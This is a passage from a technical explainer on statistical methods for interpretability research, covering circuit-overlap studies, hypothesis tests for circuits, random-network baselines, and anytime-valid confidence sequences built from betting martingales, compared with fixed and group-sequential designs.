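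Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the form of the input fixed and varied only how common its tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Two circuits extracted from words of the same frequency overlapped by 0.385 to 0.795, depending on the model. For words of different frequencies, the overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower. The circuits also worked well on each other's inputs, and in the four larger models the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

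Circuits can differ a good deal in their connections and still do the same job, so low overlap alone doesn't show that a model uses different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues' failed transfer is better evidence of a real difference, but it comes from one pair of sentences. A researcher who wants a claim that will hold up on new data is usually safer saying "this circuit has a mean score of at least 0.90" than "these are the connections that matter".

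The researcher also has to specify what keeping a circuit means. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one was selected. The looser rule raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Testing a circuit against an ideal or a random alternative

There are ways to make a circuit claim testable other than a mean score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed a test for each of three properties that an ideal circuit would have.

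The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outperforms the full model on a random input. If the two are equally good, this should happen about half the time, and the test allows anything between 40% and 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the remaining model is statistically unrelated to the full model's. Any remaining relationship means that some task information lies outside the circuit. The minimality test removes the circuit's connections one at a time and compares the damage with that from removing a connection on a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing useful.

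The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained models: the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and circuits in smaller models for continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and completing a Python function's documentation (docstring).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
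|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The minimality failures were substantial. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

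The equivalence results are harder to interpret because the test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails even if its mean recovery is 0.99, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half passes. The null hypothesis for equivalence and independence is also that the circuit has the desirable property, so a circuit passes whenever the data are too weak to show otherwise. Shi and colleagues did not study how often bad circuits pass. For a claim such as θ ≥ 0.90, the null hypothesis is instead that the mean is lower, so a researcher with weak data cannot establish the claim.

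Shi and colleagues' more flexible tests have this safer direction. They drew 100 random circuits and counted how many were less faithful to the full model than the candidate. The candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to support the conclusion, at the 5% level, that it beats more than 90% of random circuits. This test fits the form θ = E[Y(X, I)] if I is a randomly drawn circuit instead of an intervention, and Y is 1 when the candidate wins and 0 when it loses. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three ideal tests but still did significantly better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections.

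Another comparison uses a random network instead of a random circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. A simple classifier could still use the model's activations on 300 film reviews to predict, better than chance, whether a review was positive.

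One proposal is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on a copy with random weights, and to claim only what the trained network adds. In a test on classifiers trained on activations, some findings disappeared and others shrank considerably. Randomising a single block of the network, or using a partly trained version, gives a more specific comparison.

A random network is a good baseline for fidelity, where a high score may be easy to get. If a simplified random network agrees with its random original 95% of the time, then 0.95 is a poor threshold for a claim about what training produced. A random network works less well as a baseline for recovery because it has not learned the task. Its outputs on clean and corrupted sentences will hardly differ in the relevant way, so computing recovery will involve dividing by numbers near zero. Random sets of heads in the trained model are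 a more useful baseline for recovery.

### Why a threshold is often easier than an exact value

A claim like "mean recovery is at least 0.90" is one-sided, so the researcher needs only a lower limit above 0.90, not a precise estimate of the mean. For fidelity, F ≥ 0.90 is equivalent to a disagreement rate R ≤ 0.10, so the researcher needs an upper limit on R.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. An ordinary 95% interval of plus or minus 0.01 requires (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)², or about 864 runs. A one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.90 requires only about 38 runs if the sample average is 0.94. Putting the whole 5% error allowance on one side lowers the multiplier to 1.645, but most of the reduction comes from the distance between the average and the threshold, which is 0.04 instead of 0.01. These counts assume a sample size fixed in advance. Anytime-valid bounds require more runs,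 but the number still falls as the distance grows.

The advantage disappears when the mean is close to the threshold. With a sample average of 0.905, the same calculation gives about 2,400 runs, and if the true mean is exactly 0.90, more data will not help. A researcher in that position can report the lower limit itself. A lower limit of 0.89 supports the claim that the mean is at least 0.89, even if the original aim was 0.90. But the researcher can't wait for the results before deciding whether to report a lower or an upper limit, because each has a 5% chance of error and the choice could raise the total to 10%.

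## How a bound can hold at every sample size

A researcher whose lower limit is 0.89 after 100 runs will usually want to do more runs and check again. That requires a new interval after every run and a guarantee that covers all the intervals together.

Ordinary methods can also give an interval C_n for every sample size n, but they guarantee each one separately:

for each n, P(C_n contains θ) ≥ 1 − α.

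A confidence sequence meets a stronger condition:

P(C_n contains θ for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In a confidence sequence, the words "for every n" are inside the probability, which *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes as the key difference. Suppose 20 researchers run the same experiment, and each computes an ordinary 95% interval after 100 runs and another after 200. One researcher's interval misses θ at 100 runs, and a different researcher's misses it at 200. The miss rate is 5% at each sample size, but two of the 20 researchers, or 10%, had a wrong interval at some point. If a large number of researchers used 95% confidence sequences instead, at most about 5% of them would ever have a wrong interval, however long they continued.

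### Why the guarantee covers unplanned stopping

If every interval contains θ, so does the one at which the researcher happens to stop. So the chance that this interval misses θ is no larger than the chance that any interval ever does, which is at most α. The researcher does not have to write down a stopping rule, or even have one. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical laboratory that might stop because it ran out of money, because the effect looked large enough, or because its staff had settled for a less ambitious goal. The guarantee is the same in each case.

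A method that is valid under every stopping rule must also be valid at all sample sizes at once. Suppose an experiment stops at the first interval that misses θ. The chance of being wrong on stopping then equals the chance of ever being wrong, so a method that limits one of them to α limits both. Nobody could follow this rule without knowing θ, but stopping as soon as the interval is entirely above 0.90 comes close to it when the true mean is just below 0.90.

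Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove that the guarantee also covers sample sizes chosen in hindsight. A researcher who stopped after 600 runs can report the interval from run 300, or the narrowest one so far. The researcher can also report the overlap of all the intervals to date, because if θ lies in every interval, it lies in their overlap. The lower limit of this overlap never falls as more scores come in. If the intervals stop overlapping, at least one of them has missed θ or an assumption has failed.

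### Dividing the error level among sample sizes

The simplest confidence sequence comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is more than ε away from the true mean is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives the half-width of a fixed-sample interval:

√(log(2/α) / (2n)).

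With α = 0.05 and n = 2,000, this is √(3.69 / 4,000), or about 0.030.

To cover every sample size, Asiaee divides α among them, giving the interval at n its own error level:

α_n = 6α / (π²n²).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so all the α_n together add up to α. The chance that at least one interval misses is no larger than the sum of their separate chances of missing. This step, the union bound, limits the overall chance of an error to α. The half-width at n is then

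√(log(2/α_n) / (2n)).

At n = 2,000, α_n is about 7.6 in a billion and log(2/α_n) is 19.4, so the half-width is √(19.4 / 4,000), or about 0.070. This error level is more than six million times smaller than 0.05, yet the interval is only 2.3 times as wide as the fixed-sample one, because the half-width is proportional to the square root of log(2/α_n).

Much of that extra width is unnecessary. The union bound adds the error probabilities at different sample sizes as if the errors never coincided, although the interval at run 2,000 shares all but one of its scores with the previous interval. The method also allocates part of α to sample sizes at which nobody looks. A researcher who commits to looking only after every 100 runs could instead divide α among those looks, and the half-width at the twentieth look, after 2,000 runs, would be about 0.050.

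A further loss comes from Hoeffding's inequality itself, which depends only on the range of the scores. It has to hold even when half the scores are 0 and half are 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, so its interval is just as wide for patching scores with a standard deviation of 0.15. Betting methods avoid all three losses but need a little more computation.

### Test martingales and Ville's inequality

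Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each score before it appears. The odds are fair if the null hypothesis is true. Let M_n be the gambler's total after n runs. Under the null hypothesis, the expected total after the next run, given the history, equals the present total:

E[M_n | history] = M_(n−1).

The gambler may stake everything but may not borrow, so the total never falls below 0. A running total with these properties is a test martingale. If the odds under the null hypothesis are fair or worse for the gambler, the expected total can fall but not rise. The running total is then a test supermartingale, and the argument below still works.

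Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler gets rich when the null hypothesis is true:

P(M_n ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose the gambler quits as soon as the total reaches 1/α, and otherwise quits after N runs.
2. Every bet is fair, and quitting leaves the total unchanged, so the expected final total is still 1.
3. The final total is at least 1/α if the gambler reached the target and at least 0 if not. The expected final total is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the target within N runs.
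4. Since that product is at most 1, the probability is at most α. This is true for every N, however large, so it is also true if the gambler never has to quit.

The third step depends on the ban on borrowing. A gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be certain to come out ahead eventually. In their 2023 survey, Ramdas and colleagues compare this strategy to sampling until a result is significant. They also note that Ville's inequality is slightly conservative because the total usually overshoots 1/α.

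Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. By step 3, an e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's total is an e-value at any fixed n and, by step 2, whenever the gambler decides to stop. A running quantity that is an e-value under every stopping rule is called an e-process.

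E-processes are more general than test martingales, which matters when the null hypothesis allows many distributions. The hypothesis "mean recovery is at most 0.90", for example, allows scores with any spread and any mean up to 0.90. One way to build an e-process is to compute a separate test martingale for each distribution in the null hypothesis and report the smallest value. A large value is then evidence against all of the distributions. For some null hypotheses, an e-process can grow even though no test martingale can. The survey gives the example of exchangeability, the hypothesis that the order of the observations carries no information.

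A confidence sequence remains valid at a moment chosen in hindsight, but the value of an e-process at such a moment may not be an e-value. For example, the gambler's highest total can have an expected value above 1 under the null hypothesis. The researcher can still reject the null hypothesis at level α if the total reached 1/α and later fell, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever reaching 1/α under the null hypothesis by α.

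### Betting against a candidate mean

To turn the game into an interval for a mean score, a researcher bets against one candidate value m at a time. In the version that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed, the wealth after n scores Y_1, …, Y_n is

K_n(m) = (1 + λ_1(Y_1 − m)) × (1 + λ_2(Y_2 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m)).

The bet λ_t may depend on the history but not on Y_t. A positive bet gains when the score is above m, and a negative bet when it is below. Keeping λ_t between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m ensures no factor is negative. If m is the true mean, the expected value of each factor is 1 + λ_t × 0 = 1, so the wealth is a test martingale.

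Take an intervention that either succeeds (1) or fails (0), a candidate success rate of 0.5 and a constant bet of 0.5.

| Run | Outcome | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.46 |

Three successes in four runs are weak evidence against a rate of 0.5. The gambler's wealth is 1.46, far below the 20 needed to reject that rate at α = 0.05.

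The game is fair only if the gambler bets before seeing the score. A gambler who saw each score first could bet 0.5 on every success and −0.5 on every failure, and gain 25% each time. Fourteen runs would then be enough to reject a success rate of 0.5 even if it were true.

The scores do not have to be independent. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe an opponent who sees all the past scores and the next bet, then chooses the distribution of the next score. The guarantee still holds if that distribution has mean θ. A researcher's own choices must meet the same condition. For example, drawing extra sentences from a difficult template changes the mean, so the wealth is no longer a test martingale unless the researcher reweights the scores.

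### From wealth to an interval

The researcher plays this game against every candidate m on the same scores. The interval at n consists of the candidates that have survived:

C_n = {m : K_n(m) < 1/α}.

Suppose 92 of 100 patches succeed and the researcher wants only a lower limit, so all the bets are positive. With a constant bet of 0.5, each success multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5(1 − m) and each failure by 1 − 0.5m.

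| Candidate success rate | Wealth after 92 successes and 8 failures | Ruled out at α = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 108 | yes |
| 0.83 | 25 | yes |
| 0.84 | 15 | no |
| 0.90 | 0.7 | no |

The lower limit is a little above 0.83. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound with divided error would give 0.67 on the same data.

The researcher has tested infinitely many candidate means but needs no correction for multiple testing, because only one candidate is the true mean. The interval is wrong only if the gambler wins the game against that candidate, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of this to α.

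To get both a lower and an upper limit, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the starting money between a gambler who bets that the mean is above m and one who bets that it is below. If each starts with half, one of them has to multiply that half by 2/α, which is 40 when α is 0.05, to rule out m.

The surviving candidates are guaranteed to form an interval if the bets are the same for every m, apart from a limit on their size of c/m for upward bets and c/(1 − m) for downward bets, where c is a constant below 1. Raising m then never increases the upward gambler's wealth and never reduces the downward gambler's. The upward gambler therefore rules out candidates from the bottom and the downward gambler from the top, leaving one unbroken range.

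Bets that depend on m in other ways can leave gaps, and so can averaging the two gamblers' wealth instead of taking the larger share. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that averaging left no gaps in practice and gave slightly tighter intervals. If a gap appears, reporting the whole range from the lowest surviving value to the highest keeps the guarantee, because adding values to the set can't raise its chance of missing θ. Searching for the endpoints by repeatedly halving a range, as Asiaee's program does, assumes there are no gaps. Testing a fine grid of candidate means is a simple way to check that assumption.

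### How large the bets should be

The guarantee holds for any rule that sets bets from the history, so a bad rule makes the bound wider but leaves it valid. Maximizing expected wealth is an obvious aim but a bad rule, for example when the candidate success rate is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.75.

| Constant bet | Expected factor per run | Typical growth factor per run | Runs to reach 20 at that growth |
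|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 23 |
| 1.9 | 1.48 | 0.78 | never |

A bet of 1.9 has the highest expected wealth, but only because of rare, enormous wins. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 0.05, and a quarter of the runs fail, so the gambler ends nearly every long experiment with almost nothing. The average logarithm of the factors determines the typical growth factor, because the logarithms of successive factors add up and their average approaches a fixed value in a long experiment. John Kelly proposed maximising this average in 1956. According to the survey by Ramdas and colleagues, doing so also minimises the expected time for the wealth to reach 1/α when α is small and the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

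For modest bets, the growth-maximising choice is roughly

λ = (θ − m) / (σ² + (θ − m)²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, this gives 0.25 / (0.1875 + 0.0625) = 1. Scores with little spread call for larger bets, which rule out wrong candidates sooner. This is how betting intervals become narrow when scores vary little, without anyone having to know the variance in advance.

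Since the gambler doesn't know θ or σ, the bets have to rely on past scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a default that uses a running estimate of the variance and shrinks the bets over time. Asiaee uses the online Newton step, a rule from machine learning that adjusts the bet after each score:

λ_(n+1) = λ_n + 2.22 × g_n / A_n, cut off at −1/2 and 1/2,

where g_n = (Y_n − m) / (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m)) and A_n is 1 plus the sum of the squared g values so far. The quantity g_n is the rate at which the logarithm of the wealth would have risen if the last bet had been slightly larger. The rule therefore moves the bet in the direction that would have helped, by smaller steps as A_n grows. In Asiaee's tests of GPT-2 small circuits, this reduced the half-width at 2,000 runs from about 0.070 to about 0.005.

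### A test with no failures

The limit on bet size can matter more than the rule for choosing bets. Suppose a researcher wants to show that an intervention fails less than 10% of the time, and every trial succeeds.

In a fixed-sample test, the researcher chooses the number of trials, n, in advance and claims a failure rate below 0.10 only if no trial fails. If the true failure rate were 0.10, the chance of n straight successes would be 0.9^n. That chance first drops below 0.05 at n = 29, where it is 0.047.

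A gambler bets on the same data against a success rate of 0.90. With the bet capped at 1/2, each success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. Since 1.05^61 is 19.6 and 1.05^62 is 20.6, the researcher needs 62 successes in a row to reach the threshold of 20, more than twice as many as with the fixed-sample test.

The cap causes the whole difference. The largest bet that keeps the wealth from going negative is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With this bet, each success multiplies the wealth by 1/0.9, so after n successes the wealth is 1 / 0.9^n. It passes 20 at n = 29, the same number of successes the fixed-sample test needs. But a single failure multiplies the wealth by 0, and the gambler can't recover. Ramdas and colleagues call this betting the farm. A bet of three quarters of the maximum shows the trade-off between growing the wealth quickly and surviving a failure.

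| Bet against 0.90 | Effect of a success | Effect of a failure | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | × 1.05 | × 0.55 | 62 | 75 |
| 0.83 | × 1.083 | × 0.25 | 38 | 56 |
| 1.11 | × 1.111 | × 0 | 29 | never |

The fixed-sample test has the same weakness as the maximum bet. A researcher who plans 29 trials and sees one failure can't make the claim or extend the experiment. Planning for up to one failure would have required 46 trials.

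For outcomes of 0 and 1 with true mean θ, the bet against m that maximises growth is (θ − m) / (m(1 − m)). Against m = 0.90, this is 0.56 if the intervention fails 5% of the time, 0.89 if it fails 2% of the time, and the maximum allowed bet of 1.11 only if it never fails. A cap of 1/2 is therefore reasonable for an intervention with a few failures but too low for one that almost never fails. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping upward bets at 1/2 or 3/4 of the maximum instead, which is 0.56 or 0.83 against m = 0.90.

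This case came up when Asiaee compared the digit classifier with an exact copy of itself. The two networks never disagreed, and the betting method needed 64 samples to certify a fidelity of 0.90. Under his formula, the first three bets are 0, 0.22 and 0.43, because the rule starts from 0, and every later bet is at the cap. This slow start adds two samples to the 62.

### Mixtures and the log log n rate

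The gambler can divide the starting money among several accounts, each with its own constant bet, instead of adjusting one bet. Each account is a test martingale, so their total is one too. If ten accounts start with a tenth of the money each, the total is always at least a tenth of what the best of the ten bets would have produced with all the starting money. Not knowing the best bet therefore reduces wealth by at most a factor of 10, which an account growing by 14% per run makes up in about 18 runs. This is the method of mixtures, which goes back to Ville.

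A continuous spread of bets sometimes leads to a formula for the interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give one for a normal (bell-shaped) spread. For scores between 0 and 1, the half-width is

√((v + ρ) × log((v + ρ) / (α²ρ))) / n, with v = n/4.

The constant ρ, which the researcher chooses in advance, determines the sample size at which the bound is tightest. At α = 0.05, setting ρ to about v/8.2 makes the bound tightest at the n corresponding to v. A bound tuned for 2,000 runs has a half-width of about 0.034 at that sample size, slightly more than the 0.030 of the fixed-sample Hoeffding interval. A poor guess widens the bound only a little, since a bound tuned for 200 runs has a half-width of about 0.036 at 2,000.

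Howard and colleagues also refined the idea of dividing α. Their method, stitching, divides α among blocks of time, each longer than the last by a fixed factor, and uses one straight-line bound within each block. If each block is twice as long as the one before, run 2,000 is only in the eleventh block, so each block gets a far larger share of α than each run would if α were divided among runs. The number of blocks grows like log n, and the bound's width depends on the logarithm of that number, so the formula contains log log n.

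| Method, for scores between 0 and 1 | Half-width at n = 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one sample size fixed in advance | 0.030 |
| Normal mixture, tuned for 2,000 runs | 0.034 |
| Stitching | 0.046 |
| Hoeffding, α divided among all n | 0.070 |

Because of the law of the iterated logarithm, no confidence sequence can shrink faster than √(log log n / n) in the long run. *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (2026) concludes that adaptive betting gives tighter intervals at finite sample sizes but cannot improve on this rate.

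Stitching achieves the rate, but the normal mixture's half-width shrinks more slowly, like √(log n / n). Howard and colleagues still recommend mixtures for most experiments. In one of their comparisons, the normal mixture was narrower than the alternatives with the better rate over a roughly 1,000-fold range of sample sizes, and few experiments run to 1,000 times the sample size at which they could first stop.

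The half-widths in the table don't depend on how much the scores vary, but Howard and colleagues also give a formula whose half-width does. For scores with a standard deviation of 0.15, that half-width is about 0.022 at 2,000 runs. The formula doesn't require every score to have the same mean, because it covers the average of the means the researcher sampled from. This is the wrong average for the claim if the researcher has drawn extra sentences from a difficult template.

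Researchers are still working out how best to spread the bets. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026) analyses which spreads make a test reject soonest, and uses the results to calculate how many runs, on average, an interval needs to narrow to a chosen width.

### Using a known limit on the number of runs

A researcher who can do at most 2,000 runs only needs the bound to hold through run 2,000. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) points out that most betting strategies assume an endless stream of data, and that a hard limit calls for different strategies. For example, a gambler who is close to the limit and still short of the target has little reason to save money for later.

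*Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) takes this furthest, for an interval at a single sample size fixed in advance. The gambler bets so that wealth, as a share of the target, tracks the chance of reaching the target by the last run. For independent scores from one distribution, the half-width of the resulting interval approaches 1.96 standard errors at α = 0.05, the same as the textbook interval's. The half-width of one of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's fixed-sample intervals approaches 2.72 standard errors. Unlike the textbook interval, the 2026 paper's interval has exact coverage at every sample size and doesn't require independence.

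A bound built from bets chosen for the last run remains valid if it is checked early, because by Ville's inequality any candidate the gambler rules out before the last run stays ruled out. But at an early look, this gambler will usually have ruled out fewer candidates than one who bets with early stopping in mind, so the bound is not a substitute for a confidence sequence in an open-ended experiment.

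The population can also be finite, like the set of 2,048 prompt pairs built by He et al. If a researcher scores the pairs in random order without repeats, each score also gives information about the pairs not yet scored. Suppose 950 of the first 1,000 pairs succeed. If the success rate over the whole set were 0.90, the remaining 1,048 pairs would have to contain about 893 successes, a rate of 0.852. To test 0.90, the gambler therefore bets against 0.852 on the next pair and updates this figure after every score. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the gambler's wealth is still a test martingale when the candidate is the true success rate. The interval narrows faster than it would when sampling with replacement, and after the last pair the researcher knows the mean exactly.

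### Scores without fixed limits

Raw logit differences have no fixed minimum or maximum, so without some assumption about extreme values, no method can give a useful interval for their mean with a finite-sample guarantee. For example, a score that is 10 million once in a million runs and 0 otherwise has a mean of 10, but a sample of 2,000 runs will almost always contain only zeros.

The researcher can clip the scores, which changes the estimand, or assume that extreme values are suitably rare. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced a third option, the asymptotic confidence sequence, which is the sequential counterpart of the textbook interval. It uses the sample standard deviation and needs only mild assumptions, but its coverage is approximate. As n grows, its width becomes indistinguishable from that of a sequence with an exact guarantee.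 One version replaces n/4 in the normal mixture formula with n times the sample variance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the sequence is tuned for 2,000 runs, its half-width at 2,000 runs is about 0.010, compared with 0.007 for a textbook interval, which is valid for only one look at the data.

The approximation is least reliable in the early runs. Howard and colleagues simulated scores that are −1.408 or 1 with equal probability, except for a 1% chance of a 20. The true mean is almost 0. In 50 draws there is a 61% chance that no 20 appears. The average of such a sample tends to be around −0.2 and its standard deviation is too small, so the interval is off-centre and too narrow. Their simulation included a normal mixture with an estimated variance as an example of a method without guaranteed coverage. A researcher who uses an asymptotic sequence should postpone the first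 look until the sample is large enough to include the rare values. For scores that already lie between 0 and 1, there is little reason to accept an approximate guarantee, because betting gives an exact one.

### Why every good method relies on martingales

There are many ways to build a confidence sequence besides betting. A method is admissible if no other valid method is always at least as tight and sometimes tighter. Ramdas and colleagues proved in 2020 that every admissible confidence sequence, sequential test or e-process must use nonnegative martingales, whether or not its inventor described it that way.

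When the null hypothesis is a single distribution, any test that falsely rejects with probability α can be converted into a test martingale. The martingale's value at each moment is the probability under the null hypothesis, given the data so far, that the test will eventually reject, divided by α. It starts at 1 and is never negative. Its expected next value under the null hypothesis equals its present value, because the current probability is the average of the possible next probabilities. If the test rejects, the probability becomes 1 and the martingale reaches 1/α, which is the gambler's target. When the null hypothesis allows many distributions, the argument needs a separate martingale for each.

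For scores between 0 and 1, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proved that any process that is a test martingale under every distribution with mean m has the form K_n(m) for some sequence of bets. The theorems do not identify the best bets, since a strategy that quickly rules out 0.90 when the true mean is 0.99 will be slower when the true mean is 0.92. Before the scores come in, the researcher has to decide which case to prepare for.

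## Running one certification and deciding when to stop

Besides choosing the bets, a researcher has to decide in advance what will end the experiment. A confidence sequence is one of several options, which can be compared on the simple claim that an interchange intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time. Suppose the true success rate is 95%, but the researcher doesn't know this.

### A fixed sample, or a fresh one

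The simplest plan is to run the intervention 200 times and make the claim if at most 12 runs fail. If the true rate were exactly 0.90, this would happen 3.2% of the time. (Allowing a thirteenth failure would raise the figure to 5.7%.) If the true rate is 0.95, the test has 80% power, meaning the researcher can make the claim 80% of the time. In the other 20% of experiments, the researcher can't add another hundred runs and test again, because that would be optional continuation.

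Drawing a fresh sample after free exploration removes the effect of the search, but the researcher still can't extend that sample. Running a confidence sequence on the fresh sample solves both problems. He et al. do this in their audits of language models. They estimate success rates in a pilot, write down the claim, certify it on new interventions with a rule that allows stopping at any time, and check the certified circuit on another independent sample.

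### A few planned looks

Group-sequential designs, such as Pocock's, allow a few planned looks at the data and set a stricter threshold at each than a single-look test would. Pocock's threshold is the same at every look, while the O'Brien–Fleming threshold is very strict early on and relaxes later. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, calculated an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for 20 looks and a one-sided error level of 2.5%. It requires 9.6 standard errors at the first look, 3.0 at the halfway point and 2.145 at the last. A single-look test requires 1.96, so the first 19 looks raise the final threshold only slightly.

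With alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets proposed in 1983, the researcher does not have to schedule looks at the data in advance. The researcher fixes only a maximum sample size and a function that determines how much of α is available by each fraction of that sample. Under a cubic function, an eighth of α is available at the halfway point. Each look uses the α that has become available since the previous one.

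With alpha spending, the planned maximum sample size has to be right. Spotify uses this method, and its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* reports simulations of online experiments. When an experiment ran past its planned size, the error rate rose from 5% to 7% or 8%. When it ended a third short of the plan, the power of the cubic design fell from about 93% to 72%.

### The power lost to unlimited looks

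Spotify's simulations also compare alpha spending with anytime-valid tests, using two groups of 500 people, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations and 14 looks. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with 200 patients per arm, success rates of 30% and 45%, and 20 looks. Two more comparisons, both using normally distributed data, come from papers discussed below. The table gives the power in each case. The single-look figures in its first two rows come from the standard formula for comparing two averages.

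| Experiment | One look at the end | Group-sequential | Anytime-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online experiment, 14 looks | 94% | 90–93% | 67–72% |
| Clinical trial, 20 looks | 88% | 86% | 72% |
| 100 normal observations | 91% | – | 79% or 47% |
| 500 normal observations | 90% | – | 44% |

In the third row, the 79% is for a gambler who knows the true effect, and the 47% is for one who must learn it from the data. The loss also depends on the size of the effect. Across the other trials Sokolova and Sokolov simulated, the gap between the group-sequential and anytime-valid tests ranged from about 2 percentage points for a large effect to 28 for a small one.

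An anytime-valid guarantee covers every possible look at the data, so looking infrequently wastes part of it. In the clinical trial, power was 69% with five looks and 75% with a look after every pair of patients. Spotify found that with only 14 looks, simply dividing α equally among them gave 75% power, more than any anytime-valid test in the comparison.

All these experiments end at a fixed size, which is realistic for patients but less so for forward passes. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) recommends anytime-valid tests when the sample size is effectively unlimited, as it nearly is with a small language model. Suppose a gambler tests the claim about the 90% success rate using the best constant bet for a true rate of 0.95. By run 200, the gambler has certified the claim in 70% of experiments, compared with 80% for the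 fixed test. But half the experiments finish by run 139, and the unfinished ones can continue until they succeed. For a very large model, or for interventions on long agent runs, a hard limit on compute may make a group-sequential design the better choice.

### Can a fixed test become sequential for free?

In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) argue that a sequential test need not lose any power at the planned sample size. Their method tracks the probability, given the results so far, that the completed test will reject if the null hypothesis is true. This probability is the martingale from the end of the previous section before dividing by α. It starts at the test's error rate and ends at 1 if the test rejects and 0 if it doesn't.

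The theorem is correct, but "free" has a narrow meaning here, because the number reaches 1 before the end only when the remaining runs can't change the result. In the 200-run test this takes 188 successes, so the researcher can't certify before run 188. The test can fail much sooner, because the thirteenth failure rules out certification. If the true success rate is 0.80, the thirteenth failure comes at run 65 on average.

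To certify earlier, the researcher must act on a number below 1. Lan and colleagues proposed this method, called stochastic curtailment, in 1982. If the fixed test has error rate a and the researcher stops as soon as the number reaches γ, the overall error rate is at most a/γ. The 200-run test has an error rate of 3.2%, so stopping at 0.65 keeps the overall rate below 5%. The next table compares this rule with the gambler's.

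| Runs so far | Failures allowed, curtailed 200-run test | Failures allowed, betting |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | can't certify yet | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 150 | 6 | 6 |
| 200 | 12 | 10 |
| 300 | experiment over | 17 |

The curtailed test is stricter early on, more lenient at run 200, and useless afterwards. Which rule is better depends on whether the researcher knows when the experiment will have to end.

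Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, develop the same idea and set the stopping threshold by simulation, which is less wasteful than the a/γ limit. In the example from the last row of the power table, their test had 91% power with a maximum of 510 observations, compared with 90% for a fixed test with 500. Experiments with a real effect stopped after 384 observations on average.

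These methods need to know how the data are distributed under the null hypothesis. This is easy for successes and failures, because a rate of exactly 0.90 is the hardest case. For recovery scores, infinitely many distributions have a mean of 0.90. Koning and van Meer handle such hypotheses by taking the smallest value over all the distributions allowed, but they warn that with a careless choice of tests, this value doesn't change until the last observation. Betting avoids the problem because it uses only the score's mean and its upper and lower limits.

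Their second result is that a researcher who abandons the test partway can use the current number as the error level of a new test on new data. After 150 runs with 7 failures, for example, the number is 0.62. Five successes in a row have a probability of 0.59 if the true rate is 0.90, so the researcher may announce a new test that will confirm the claim if the next five runs all succeed and will end at any failure. But a researcher who completes all 200 runs and sees a thirteenth failure has an error level of 0, so no new data can make that test succeed.

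### The Bayesian answer

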